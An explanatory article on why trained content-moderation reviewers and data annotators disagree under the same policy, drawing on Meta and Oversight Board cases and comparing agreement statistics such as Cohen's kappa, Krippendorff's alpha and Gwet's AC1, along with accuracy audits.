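# Disagreement among trained reviewers applying the same content policy

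## What it means for reviewers to disagree under one policy

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images and videos may stay on an online platform. Platform companies write rules on matters such as hate speech, harassment and graphic violence, and they train people to apply those rules to one item after another. AI developers similarly pay people to label text by a written standard so that a model can learn from the labels. Both groups are reviewers, meaning people trained to apply a written policy to items.

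Reviewers with the same training and the same rules often disagree about whether to remove a post. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, acknowledges the problem in *Helping reviewers make the right calls*, a public page from November 2024. The company writes that in theory two reviewers would always decide alike, but that judgments can vary where policies "are not sufficiently prescriptive". This explanation attributes disagreement to the wording of the rules. It doesn't account for reviewers who misread a post or whose own sense of what is hateful influences their decision.

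### From the rule to the verdict

Meta has described its process in pages for users and in answers to its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions and makes binding rulings on individual posts. Meta's public rule on hate speech, the *Hateful Conduct* policy, prohibits direct attacks on people on the basis of "protected characteristics" such as race, national origin, religion or disability. It sorts these attacks into two tiers by severity and places dehumanising comparisons in Tier 1, the more severe tier.

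Meta's reviewers work from internal guidance as well as the public text. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) note in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that a whistleblower shared a 300-page set of this guidance that year. The internal guidance can decide a case by itself. The public rule exempts attacks on less than half of a group, but it gives no instruction for a post that leaves the proportion unclear. Under the internal guidance, such a post stays up. A German post of 2024, which declared that the country needed no more "gang rape specialists", stayed on Facebook for that reason, according to the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025). The public and internal texts can also differ. In *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), a ruling on posts from the riots of summer 2024, the Board complained of discrepancies between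 Meta's public wording and its internal guidelines, and asked the company to state publicly that its ban on severe threats covers threats against places as well as people. "The policy" is therefore several documents, and two reviewers may have absorbed different parts of them.

According to Meta's *How review teams are trained*, reviewers spend at least 80 hours with a live instructor, then practise on a copy of the review tool. Afterwards they receive a report on where they apply the policies accurately and where they need more practice. They continue to receive coaching and refresher sessions on the job. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* similarly describes teaching reviewers the reasons behind the company's policies and periodically checking their decisions for consistency.

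Automated systems remove a large amount of material before anyone sees it and send what they cannot settle to reviewers, as Meta's *How review teams work* explains. Each reviewer has their own queue of posts. The review tool highlights slurs, defines certain words and sometimes supplies context, for instance that a term is an insult from one speaker but used with pride by another. The reviewer then gives a verdict or escalates the item to specialists. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a study built on workshops with 33 practitioners, describes the typical commercial moderator as someone who judges hundreds of items a day, in seconds each, relying on memory of complex policies that change often.

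Most of these reviewers do not work for the platform whose rules they apply. In January 2022 Meta counted over 15,000 reviewers at partner companies, working at more than 20 sites and in more than 50 languages. That workforce is now shrinking. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take on content enforcement over the next few years, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported the corresponding cut in work for outside vendors. Language models had already replaced roughly half of the company's human moderation requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays the Financial Times. The models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, according to the same article, so their training data includes those reviewers' disagreements.

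Data annotators, the other kind of reviewer, produce such material on purpose. Blackwell lists outsourcing firms such as Accenture, Cognizant and TaskUs as suppliers of both moderation and data labelling, so the two jobs are less distinct than their titles suggest. Training is different in research projects. For *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), researchers recruited people who knew the politics of Myanmar but were not necessarily experts on hate speech. The recruits worked in pairs, and each person labelled 100 posts a day for four days. After a first batch, each pair went through the posts they had labelled differently on a call with a training facilitator.

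Disagreement can be observed only when at least two people label the same post, and often only one does. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hostility to immigrants on TikTok, the main round of labelling assigned 950 items to three annotators each and 3,800 items to one annotator each, so disagreement could not be observed on four fifths of the material. Similarly, when only one moderator reviews a post, nobody finds out whether another would have decided differently.

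### An invented post

Suppose a platform has this rule: "Do not make dehumanising comparisons about people on the basis of their nationality or religion." A user posts "They are a plague on this town" above a photo of a migrant shelter. A reviewer has to answer three questions to reach a verdict.

- Who are "they"?
- Does "plague" dehumanise the people it describes?
- Does the rule cover migrants?

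The photo suggests that "they" are the people in the shelter, but the user may mean the charity that runs it, the council that approved it, or the protesters who gather outside. The outcome of real cases can depend on such readings. One post from the UK riots was an image, probably AI-generated, of four Muslim men chasing a crying toddler past the Houses of Parliament. Meta read it as a reference to the particular man or men falsely rumoured to have carried out a stabbing in Southport, and left it up. The Oversight Board read it as an attack on Muslims in general, and pointed out that the city, the number of attackers and the victim in the image did not match the Southport stabbing.

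"Plague" names a disease, but people also use it for everyday nuisances. Meta's list of dehumanising comparisons shows how much a decision about the word can depend on the policy's exact wording. The current list names bacteria, viruses and microbes. An earlier version, preserved in the policy's change log, also named disease, with cancer as an example. A reviewer using the earlier list would find a close match for "plague", while one using the current list has to decide whether calling people a disease amounts to comparing them to a pathogen.

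Coverage may be the hardest of the three questions. Being a migrant is neither a nationality nor a religion, so one reviewer will say that the rule does not apply. Another will say that everybody in town knows which countries the people in the shelter come from, and that "migrant" stands in for those nationalities. The invented rule has no clause to settle this. Meta's policy does, treating immigration status as a "quasi-protected" characteristic, which means that migrants are protected from Tier 1 attacks, including dehumanising comparisons, but not from milder ones.

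The post breaks the rule only if all three answers point to a violation, so a little disagreement on each question can produce much more disagreement on the verdict. Suppose, for illustration, that eight in ten reviewers would answer each question in favor of a violation, and that the answers are independent. Then about 51% of reviewers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would find a violation, and two reviewers picked at random would reach the same verdict only about half the time, though they would agree on any single question 68% of the time. Reviewers can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. A reviewer who thinks "they" are the council and a reviewer who thinks migrants have no protection will both leave the post up, but they will disagree on the next post that names migrants outright.

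### Agreement, accuracy, self-consistency and the rule itself

People in the trade use "consistent" for several different things, and evidence about one of them is easily taken for evidence about another.

Agreement is how often reviewers give the same item the same verdict. In the pilot for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, six annotators labelled the same 200 items. Their average agreement was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Across the pilot and the main round, one annotator applied the anti-immigrant label to 34–37% of items, while the others applied it to between 16% and 29%. These figures don't establish which annotators were right.

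Accuracy is how often a reviewer's verdict matches a reference label, which is the verdict that an auditor, expert, panel or other authority has declared correct. In 2026, Meta claimed that its new AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes this claim alongside employees' complaints of the opposite. The claim is about accuracy, so it is meaningful only relative to whoever decided which verdicts were mistakes.

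Self-consistency is a reviewer's agreement with their own earlier verdicts. A reviewer who removes the plague post on Monday but leaves up an identical copy on Thursday is not self-consistent. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues for measuring self-consistency separately. People asked to name the best ice cream flavour, for example, aren't expected to agree with each other, but each should give the same answer when asked twice. The paper reports no known earlier work on labelling hate speech that had checked for this. On a platform, the check has to account for changes in policy. Meta used to forbid the claim that most migrants are thieves and has allowed it since January 2025. A reviewer who removed such a post in December 2024 and left up an identical one two months later was following the policy both times.

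Whether the rule itself is sound is a separate question, which no audit of reviewers can settle. Meta left up the German post about "gang rape specialists" under an internal presumption that an unclear generalisation refers to a minority of the group. A majority of the Oversight Board thought the post broke the public rule as it stood, and also wanted the presumption reversed, so that users would have to write "some immigrants" if they meant some. A minority thought this would put an undue burden on users. Reviewers who always applied the presumption correctly would have left up every post of this kind, which is the outcome the majority objected to.

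Reviewers can all agree and still be wrong, so agreement is not a reliable measure of accuracy, even though it is the easiest of these to observe. In the Oversight Board's 2022 *Knin cartoon* case, a Croatian page had posted an edited cartoon of the Pied Piper in which rats take over the city of Knin, a piper lures them into a tractor, and they vanish for good. The video never mentions Serbs, but the references were clear to viewers in the region because Croatian forces retook Knin in 1995 in an operation that drove out ethnic Serbs, some of whom fled on tractors. Users reported the video 397 times. Croatian-speaking reviewers judged it about 40 times and found no violation each time, and nobody escalated it. Meta later concluded that all of these verdicts were errors, and the Board agreed.

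So the reviewers all made the same wrong decision. Their agreement also helped keep the error from being corrected, because once they had cleared the video a certain number of times, an automatic system rejected further reports without another review.

These errors don't necessarily show carelessness. Meta tells its reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent, so that their verdicts are uniform. The Oversight Board inferred that the reviewers had taken the letter to require an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Meta's own policy team first read it in much the same way and removed the video only for violating the "spirit" of the rule. The team changed its reading while drafting its explanation for the Board. The Board held that the letter had always covered implicit references, but admitted that the policy did not make this clear. A "wrong" verdict here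 is one that differs from the reference label Meta settled on after about 40 reviewers had judged the video and Meta had changed its own mind once.

If the correct verdict on each item is either "violation" or "no violation", then exactly one reviewer is wrong whenever two disagree. Two reviewers who disagree on 20% of items therefore have an average error rate of at least 10%, whatever the reference labels are. Agreement doesn't show how accurate they are, because two reviewers who always agree may be right every time or, as with the cartoon, wrong every time.

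### Applying a rule and giving a view

All of this assumes that a correct verdict exists. Whether one does depends on the reviewer's task, and Röttger and colleagues gave the two possibilities their now common names. In prescriptive labelling, reviewers apply the written rule and set their own view aside, while in descriptive labelling they give their own view. In an experiment in the same paper, one group of annotators answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another group, which had guidelines, answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?"

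If a hundred residents of the town answer a descriptive question about whether the plague post is hateful, and sixty say it is, the split is the result. It describes opinion in the town, as a poll would, and reducing it to "hateful" would discard what the other forty think. If a hundred trained moderators split sixty to forty over whether the post breaks the rule, the platform still has to take one action, and whichever verdict is right, at least forty moderators gave the wrong one. Either they misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines do not settle the case. Röttger and colleagues call this kind of disagreement "a call to action", either to find and correct the errors or to rewrite the passage that caused the trouble.

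Platform moderation is prescriptive by design. A moderator who finds the plague post vile but leaves it up because she reads the rule as silent on migrants is doing her job as intended. The makers of many labelled datasets, however, neither asked annotators for their own views nor gave them a rule detailed enough to replace those views. Röttger and colleagues regard the resulting labels as unfit either for surveying opinion or for encoding a single standard. When annotators split over an item in such a dataset, the labels don't show whether they held different opinions or read the rule differently.

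Descriptive and prescriptive labelling are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Some disagreement in descriptive labelling may come from a few inattentive annotators, and without a correct answer there is no sure way to identify them. In prescriptive labelling, every guideline has gaps, where reviewers have only personal judgement to go on. The Oversight Board's members had outside experts, Meta's answers to their questions and far more than a few seconds to consider the German post. They still could not agree whether a sentence about migrants that lacks "some" or "most" refers to migrants in general. Such disagreement is a problem for a platform that needs one verdict, but it is hard to see how more careful reading would have resolved it.

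## How agreement is measured

The simplest measure of agreement is a percentage. If two reviewers judge 1,000 posts and differ on 60, their percentage agreement is 94%. For larger groups, the usual figure is the share of all pairs of verdicts that match. This measure can be high even when reviewers don't apply the policy at all. Two people who each flagged 7% of posts at random would give the same verdict on 87%, because both would leave up nearly everything.

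Statisticians therefore try to remove the agreement that chance would produce. The standard correction is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 if the reviewers always agree, 0 if they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that. Several coefficients share this form but differ in how they estimate chance agreement and in what data they can handle.

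### Which coefficient suits which data

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures agreement between two reviewers who judge the same items. It estimates chance agreement from how often each reviewer uses each verdict. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from the statistician Kilem Gwet's handbook, gives an example with 100 subjects and two categories. One rater puts 55 subjects in the first category and the other puts 40 in it. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose the first category 22% of the time (0.55 × 0.40) and both choose the second 27% of the time (0.45 × 0.60), so chance agreement is 49%. They actually agree on 75 subjects, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.51.

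Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to three or more reviewers. Every item needs the same number of verdicts, but different people can review different items, which suits a project that sends each post to any three members of a larger pool. The measure estimates chance agreement from the share of each verdict pooled across all reviewers, rather than from how often each reviewer gives it. William Scott proposed the same pooling for two raters in 1955, in a coefficient called pi.

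Krippendorff's alpha can be used when the number of verdicts varies from item to item. It also works with ordered scales, so that severity ratings of 1 and 5 count as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. Items with a single verdict are excluded, so most of the main round of the TikTok study described earlier could not be included. With two reviewers and no missing verdicts, alpha is almost identical to Scott's pi. According to AgreeStat, the only difference is a small upward adjustment to alpha that hardly matters beyond about ten items.

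On the chapter's 100 subjects, all of these coefficients are 0.50 or 0.51. The choice of coefficient matters little when the two verdicts are about equally common. But when one verdict is rare, as violations usually are on a platform, the estimate of chance agreement can affect the coefficient more than the reviewers' actual decisions do.

The same formulas also work for one reviewer's first and second verdicts on the same posts, which is how researchers measure self-consistency.

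### Two samples with 94% agreement

Suppose two reviewers judge 1,000 posts drawn at random from a platform, and another two judge 1,000 posts selected so that about half break the rule.

| | Violations rare | Violations common |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers flag | 40 | 470 |
| Only reviewer A flags | 30 | 30 |
| Only reviewer B flags | 30 | 30 |
| Neither flags | 900 | 470 |
| Percentage agreement | 94% | 94% |
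| Chance agreement | 87% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Posts flagged by both, out of those flagged by anyone | 40 of 100 | 470 of 530 |

In the random sample, each reviewer flags 70 posts, or 7%. By chance, they would both flag 0.5% of posts (0.07 × 0.07) and both pass 86.5% (0.93 × 0.93), so chance agreement is 87%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.54. In the selected sample, each reviewer flags half the posts, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.88.

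Kappa equals one minus the ratio of actual disagreements to the number expected by chance. Both pairs disagree on 60 posts. In the selected sample, chance would produce 500 disagreements, and 60 is 12% of that. In the random sample, chance would produce 130, and 60 is 46% of that. The chance figure is lower in the random sample because two people who flag very little have few opportunities to differ. So kappa falls when violations are rare, even though the number of disagreements stays the same.

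The score of 0.54 seems fair to the first pair, who agreed on only 40 of the 100 posts that either of them flagged, as the last row of the table shows. If reviewer A works alone and removes the 70 posts she flagged, 30 of them would have stayed up had they gone to reviewer B. The 94% comes mostly from the 900 posts that neither flagged, many of which presumably had nothing to do with the rule. The percentage was also bound to be high, because two reviewers who each flag 7% of posts will agree on at least 86% even if they never flag the same one.

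A simple remedy is to report agreement on violations and agreement on acceptable posts separately, as Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein suggested in 1990 (recounted in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014). Agreement on violations is the share of all "violation" verdicts that the other reviewer matched. In the random sample, the reviewers gave 140 such verdicts and 80 were matched, so agreement on violations is 57%, while agreement on acceptable posts is 97%. In the selected sample, both figures are 94%. For policies with more than two labels, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) similarly recommends checking kappa for each category, since the overall figure can hide poor agreement on one of them.

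### The argument over kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate it with tables of 100 items. At 85% agreement, kappa is 0.70 when the two verdicts are about equally common, and 0.32 when one rater puts 85 items in a category and the other puts 90 in the same one. In a more extreme table, the raters agree on 90 items but kappa is −0.05, because they never agree that an item belongs in the rarer category.

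A second paradox is harder to defend. A strict reviewer paired with a lenient one can get a higher kappa than two reviewers who are about equally strict, even when both pairs agree equally often. In one of the tables, the two raters say "yes" to 60 and 70 of the 100 items, agree on 60, and get a kappa of 0.13. In another, they say "yes" to 60 and 30 items, also agree on 60, and get 0.26. The wider gap between the "yes" totals in the second table lowers the estimate of chance agreement, which raises kappa.

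Gwet objects to how Cohen's formula defines chance agreement, which is how often reviewers would agree if their verdicts were unrelated on every item. Trained reviewers aren't guessing about most posts, so it's unclear why a figure based on guessing should be subtracted from their score. Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses the same overall formula, but he assumes that reviewers flip a coin on some items and are certain about the rest. How often they guess can't be observed, so he approximates it from how evenly the verdicts divide. Chance agreement is then 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of posts flagged, and can't exceed one half.

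For the random sample above, AC1's chance term is 0.13 and AC1 is 0.93. For the selected sample, AC1 and kappa are both 0.88. Critics of kappa like AC1 because it stays close to the percentage agreement. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. They asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials by several features, including whether the trial randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement on that feature was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88, and they treat the kappa as plainly misleading.

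That example is less convincing than it looks. One evaluator put no trials in the "community" category, while the other two put four and six there, so there was no trial that all three recognised as a community trial. If the purpose was to find such trials, a kappa near zero fairly describes how well the evaluators did.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, raise a more basic problem. AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two reviewers disagree when they independently flag the same share of posts, p. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For a given percentage agreement, it rises as violations become rarer, while kappa falls. The two people who flag 7% of posts without reading them have a kappa of 0, as they should, but an AC1 of 0.85. If they each flagged 7% and never chose the same post,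 AC1 would still be 0.84. It would be odd to use AC1 as the main check on whether moderators recognise the same violations.

When verdicts divide evenly, the approximation behind AC1 implies that at least one reviewer was guessing on every item. But verdicts can divide evenly simply because someone built the sample so that half its items were violations.

The best experimental evidence against kappa comes from *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), in which over 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers assembled these judgements into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings. Because they had set the lengths themselves, they could estimate how much of the agreement came from guessing and subtract it to get a "true" reliability. Percentage agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability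 across sessions, and AC1 explained 72%. Kappa, pi and alpha each explained 31%, and were on average more than 30 percentage points too low. True reliability was about the same (0.55 or 0.56) whether the categories divided 50:50 or 99:1, but average kappa fell from 0.37 at 50:50 to 0.04 at 99:1.

This shows that kappa can badly overestimate how much agreement comes from guessing. It is weaker evidence that percentage agreement is the better measure for content policies. True reliability in the experiment is percentage agreement minus a correction for guessing, so the two were always likely to track each other fairly closely. True reliability also covers all items, so raters in a 99:1 sample could miss every instance of the rare category and barely lower their score. Percentage agreement is adequate if a platform wants to know how often reviewers agree across a whole queue, but to know whether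 they find the same violations, it needs kappa or, better, the separate figure for agreement on violations.

### Comparing samples with different prevalence

Ranking studies by their kappas is risky because kappa depends on prevalence, the share of items in a sample that break the rule. Two reviewers who each catch 95% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of acceptable posts, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on 90.5% of posts in any sample. But their kappa will be 0.81 if half the posts break the rule and 0.45 if 5% do. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated that an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that prevalence, the two reviewers' kappa will be about 0.05.

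The reviewers and their skills are the same at every prevalence. The 0.05 reflects how they actually perform on this material, because at that prevalence about 95% of the posts each reviewer flags are acceptable, and the two reviewers mostly make different mistakes. But someone who read it as a measure of their training and compared it with the 0.81 would wrongly conclude that they had become much worse. AC1 also depends on prevalence, and would rise from 0.81 to 0.89 as violations became rarer.

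Offensive material is more common in some datasets than in others, because some researchers sample at random and others search for it. Even within one dataset, how common a label is can have a large effect on kappa. In Hou (2024), *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, two trained annotators labelled the same 400 tweets for whether the language was directed at another person and whether it was toxic. They agreed on 91.5% of tweets for the first label and 92.5% for the second, a difference of four tweets, but the kappas were 0.59 and 0.75. These figures imply chance agreement of about 79% for the first label and 70% for the second, which accounts for most of the gap in kappa. Rarity also helps explain why Tonneau and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.25 for scams with raw agreement above 97%.

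Percentages can't be ranked across such samples either, as the two pairs with 94% agreement show. The only real solution is for researchers to publish the four counts, so that readers can calculate any of these statistics. If they don't, they should at least report the prevalence.

### "Moderate" and "substantial" agreement

Papers often translate kappa into words, using bands that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977:

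| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Above 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions of the kappa scale were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. Zhao and colleagues mention different fixed benchmarks, 0.67 and 0.80, so one reader may consider a kappa of 0.65 "substantial" while another considers it inadequate.

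The bands are also not adjusted for prevalence. Reviewers agreed on 94% of posts in both samples above, but their agreement would be rated "moderate" in the random sample and "almost perfect" in the selected one. When violations are rare, small changes can move a result into another band. If both reviewers had flagged ten of the 60 disputed posts in the random sample, five from each reviewer's list, kappa would have risen from 0.54 ("moderate") to 0.64 ("substantial"). The same change in the selected sample would have raised kappa from 0.88 to 0.90.

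Researchers sometimes apply Landis and Koch's labels for kappa to AC1 as well, which makes the labels even less informative. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so their agreement was "moderate" by one coefficient and "substantial" by the other. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should use the labels for AC1, because Landis and Koch devised them for kappa and AC1 is usually higher.

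A defensible agreement threshold would have to start from the errors a project can tolerate. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, object that existing thresholds lack context and rest on "arbitrary 'rules of thumb'". They took 300 time measurements by experts and simulated 4,900 evaluators with known amounts of error to see how much error a given level of agreement implies. A platform could do something similar if it had reference labels it trusted. It would presumably accept more error when deciding which posts to show less often than when deciding which users to ban.

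### Agreement on individual posts

All these coefficients summarise a whole sample, so they can't show which posts reviewers disagreed about. One can calculate agreement for each post as the share of reviewer pairs who gave it the same verdict. This needs no extra data, because Zec and colleagues' formula for overall agreement is the average of these figures.

Suppose ten reviewers judge 100 posts. Ten people form 45 pairs. If nine of them give one verdict and one dissents, 36 pairs match, so agreement on that post is 80%. If they split five to five, only 20 pairs match, which is 44%. Now compare two possible results:

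- On every post, nine reviewers agree and one dissents.
- On 64 posts all ten agree, and on the other 36 they split five to five.

Overall agreement is 80% both in the case with a lone dissenter on every post and in the case with 36 evenly divided posts. If half of all verdicts in each case are "violation", Fleiss' kappa is also the same, at 0.60. But the people running the project should respond differently to each. In the first case, they should check whether the dissenter is always the same person, who may have misunderstood the rule, or a different person each time, which suggests occasional carelessness. In the second, retraining one person would achieve little. It would be better to read the divided posts together and look for a clause that reviewers interpret differently, or for context that only some of them had. The second case also leaves more than a third of the posts without a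 majority verdict, while every post in the first has a clear one.

Few projects collect enough verdicts per post to tell these patterns apart. With two reviewers, agreement on a post can only be 0% or 100%. With three, a two-to-one split could come from a post that divides reviewers evenly or one on which nine in ten would agree. If verdicts are independent, three reviewers will split on the first kind 75% of the time and on the second 27%, so a single split is weak evidence of which kind of post it is. One affordable compromise is to have more people review a small subset of the posts, as the TikTok study did in its pilot.

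## What platform accuracy audits show

Platforms check their reviewers' work, typically by having a second, usually more senior reviewer judge a sample of posts that the first reviewer has already decided. The platform calls the share of matching verdicts the first reviewer's accuracy. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2024) briefly states that the company regularly audits random samples of decisions made by software and by people, and measures them against its "expectations for policy enforcement".

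An audit score measures how often a reviewer agrees with an auditor, whose decision is treated as correct. Auditors also make mistakes, and platforms rarely publish how often two auditors would agree. The score alone therefore can't show whose mistakes caused the disagreements. A reviewer who judges every post correctly will score 90% if the auditor is right on only 90% of them. A reviewer who gets 10% of the posts wrong will also score 90% if the auditor makes no mistakes. If each of them is right on about 95% of the posts and their mistakes are unrelated, the score will again be about 90%.

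Some features of an audit can raise reviewers' scores without making them more accurate. An auditor who can see the first verdict may tend to agree with it. Auditors who had the same training as the reviewers may also tend to agree with them. An auditor who read the rule on dehumanisation the same way as the Croatian-speaking reviewers would have marked all their verdicts on the Knin cartoon as correct.

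Small samples make audit scores noisy. If an auditor checks 50 posts by a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the score will usually fall between 82% and 98% by chance alone. A platform that ranked its staff on such scores would be ranking them partly by luck.

### From accuracy to agreement

How often two reviewers agree depends on whether they make their mistakes on the same posts. Even if the auditor is flawless and each reviewer is 90% accurate on yes-or-no verdicts, those accuracy rates don't determine how often the two agree.

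| Where the errors fall | Each reviewer's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same post | 90% | 80% |
| Independently, on any post | 90% | 82% |
| On a hard fifth of posts, decided by coin toss | 90% | 90% |
| Always on the same posts | 90% | 100% |

If two reviewers are each right on 90% of posts and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Only one wrong verdict is possible for each post, so they also agree when both are wrong, and their total agreement is 82%.

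If two reviewers judge the easy 80% of posts correctly and toss a coin for the other 20%, each is right on half of the hard posts and 90% accurate overall. Their coin tosses match on half of the hard posts, so they also agree on 90% of all posts.

With independent errors, every post has the same 18% chance of splitting the reviewers, and more careful work would help everywhere. In the coin-toss case, reviewers always agree on easy posts but are effectively guessing on hard ones. Adding a third reviewer to settle splits wouldn't help, because the majority of three random guesses is still random. Users who post something difficult will get a random verdict even though the reviewers have a respectable accuracy score.

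High accuracy, like high percentage agreement, is easy to achieve when violations are rare. In a queue where 7% of posts break the rule, a reviewer who leaves everything up is 93% accurate. An accuracy figure for hate speech is hard to interpret unless the platform also reports the share of audited posts that broke the rule and separate error rates for violating and acceptable posts.

### Journalists' tests of Facebook

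Journalists have obtained second decisions on individual posts by asking Facebook to reconsider them. In the best-documented attempt, in 2017, ProPublica collected more than 900 posts from readers and asked the company to explain its decisions on 49 of them. The readers who sent these in believed that reviewers had erred, mostly by leaving hate speech up. Facebook admitted that its reviewers had made a mistake in 22 cases and defended the decision in 19. In six others, it said that the content broke the rules but that no reviewer had judged it, because users had reported it incorrectly or the author had deleted it. It said it had too little information on the remaining two.

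The 22 errors Facebook conceded make up 45% of the 49 items, or 54% of the 41 on which it confirmed or withdrew a reviewer's verdict. Osofsky, Facebook's head of global operations, counted 28 violations in his statement *The Ongoing Battle to Fight Hate*. He appears to have added the six posts that nobody had judged to the 22 errors. The categories don't quite match, because ProPublica had also raised at least one post that Facebook had wrongly removed and then restored, and such a post would not be a violation.

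These percentages don't estimate how often Facebook's reviewers made mistakes, because readers chose posts whose outcome they objected to, and nobody checked a random sample of the decisions that users accepted. A conceded error shows that one reviewer's decision differed from the company's answer to a journalist, which someone presumably reached with more time and more at stake. It doesn't show that reviewers disagreed with each other, since others might all have made the same mistake. New America's *A Deeper Look at Facebook’s Second Update of their Civil Rights Audit* describes one way this could happen. An investigation found that Facebook's review process had failed to account for context, so Facebook removed posts that criticised or satirised hate speech.

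ProPublica's pairs of similar posts are better evidence of disagreement. In one pair, Facebook left up a graphic photo with a caption saying that the only good Muslim is a dead one, but removed a one-line comment calling for death to Muslims. Both broke the rules, but the two cases aren't fully comparable because users had reported the comment repeatedly, which may have given Facebook more chances to remove it.

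If each reviewer has a 20% chance of removing a post, ten separate reviews give it an 89% chance of removal (1 − 0.8¹⁰), assuming that a single vote is enough. Members of a feminist group, "Double Standards", reported the same posts together in the hope that one report would reach a sympathetic moderator. Facebook told ProPublica that it limits the effect of repeated reports by recognising duplicates and capping the number of reviews per post.

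Similar posts can also receive different verdicts because the rule treats them differently. The same group reported two pictures of women in shopping carts. Facebook left one up and defended the decision by saying the image lacked enough context to show non-consensual touching. It removed the other, which showed a bloodied woman, after repeated reports. Its guidelines called for removing images that mock victims of serious physical injury, so the different verdicts may reflect correct application of the policy rather than disagreement between reviewers.

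In an earlier test, NPR flagged nearly 200 posts attacking Black or white Americans, and Facebook changed its position on dozens. NPR found the verdicts inconsistent, but also learned that reviewers often couldn't see the full context, sometimes because the review tool showed only part of a conversation. A reversal by someone who can see the whole conversation doesn't show that the two people interpreted the rule differently. One source described a reviewer who "pretty much tosses a coin", which is anecdotal support for the third row of the table above.

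### What outside examiners checked

Facebook has twice invited outsiders to examine its enforcement statistics. The first group, seven academics known as the Data Transparency Advisory Group, published its findings in May 2019. According to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019), Facebook set the group's mandate and paid each member a fixed fee before the work began, so that payment could not depend on the conclusions.

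Plumb, Facebook's head of product policy research, writes in the summary *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* that the group judged the company's accuracy audits to be well designed, "if executed as described". The group received confidential briefings and could question the engineers, but it had no access to user data and no mandate to audit the labelling. It could therefore assess the plan for checking reviewers but not how well the checks worked in practice.

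The first of its 15 recommendations was that Facebook release its accuracy rates. Facebook replied that accuracy is hard to define because some content is "ambiguous", meaning that reasonable people might disagree about whether it breaks the rules. The company said it was refining its policies to reduce the amount of ambiguous content and looking for a measure of accuracy that could account for the rest.

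If reasonable people can disagree about a post, the auditor's verdict may be no better than the reviewer's. That is a fair objection to publishing a single accuracy figure, but it doesn't justify withholding rates of disagreement. A platform can have two trained people judge the same posts independently and publish how often they differ, without deciding who was right. If ambiguity is as common as Facebook suggested, they would differ often.

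Facebook rejected a proposal to compare reviewers' verdicts with users' readings of the rules as well as with an internal "correct" interpretation, saying that users often don't know or understand the rules. That seems right for prescriptive labelling, but it means the company both writes the reference labels and reports how well its staff match them.

The accounting firm EY carried out the second outside examination. It did the testing between October 2021 and March 2022, with results in May 2022, according to Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023). EY concluded that the controls over Meta's enforcement statistics were suitably designed and that the figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated. Its opinion, included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), expressly gives no assurance about how Meta identifies,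 labels or acts on violating content. If Meta had removed a thousand posts and reported a thousand removals, the count would have been accurate for EY's purposes even if every removal was a mistake.

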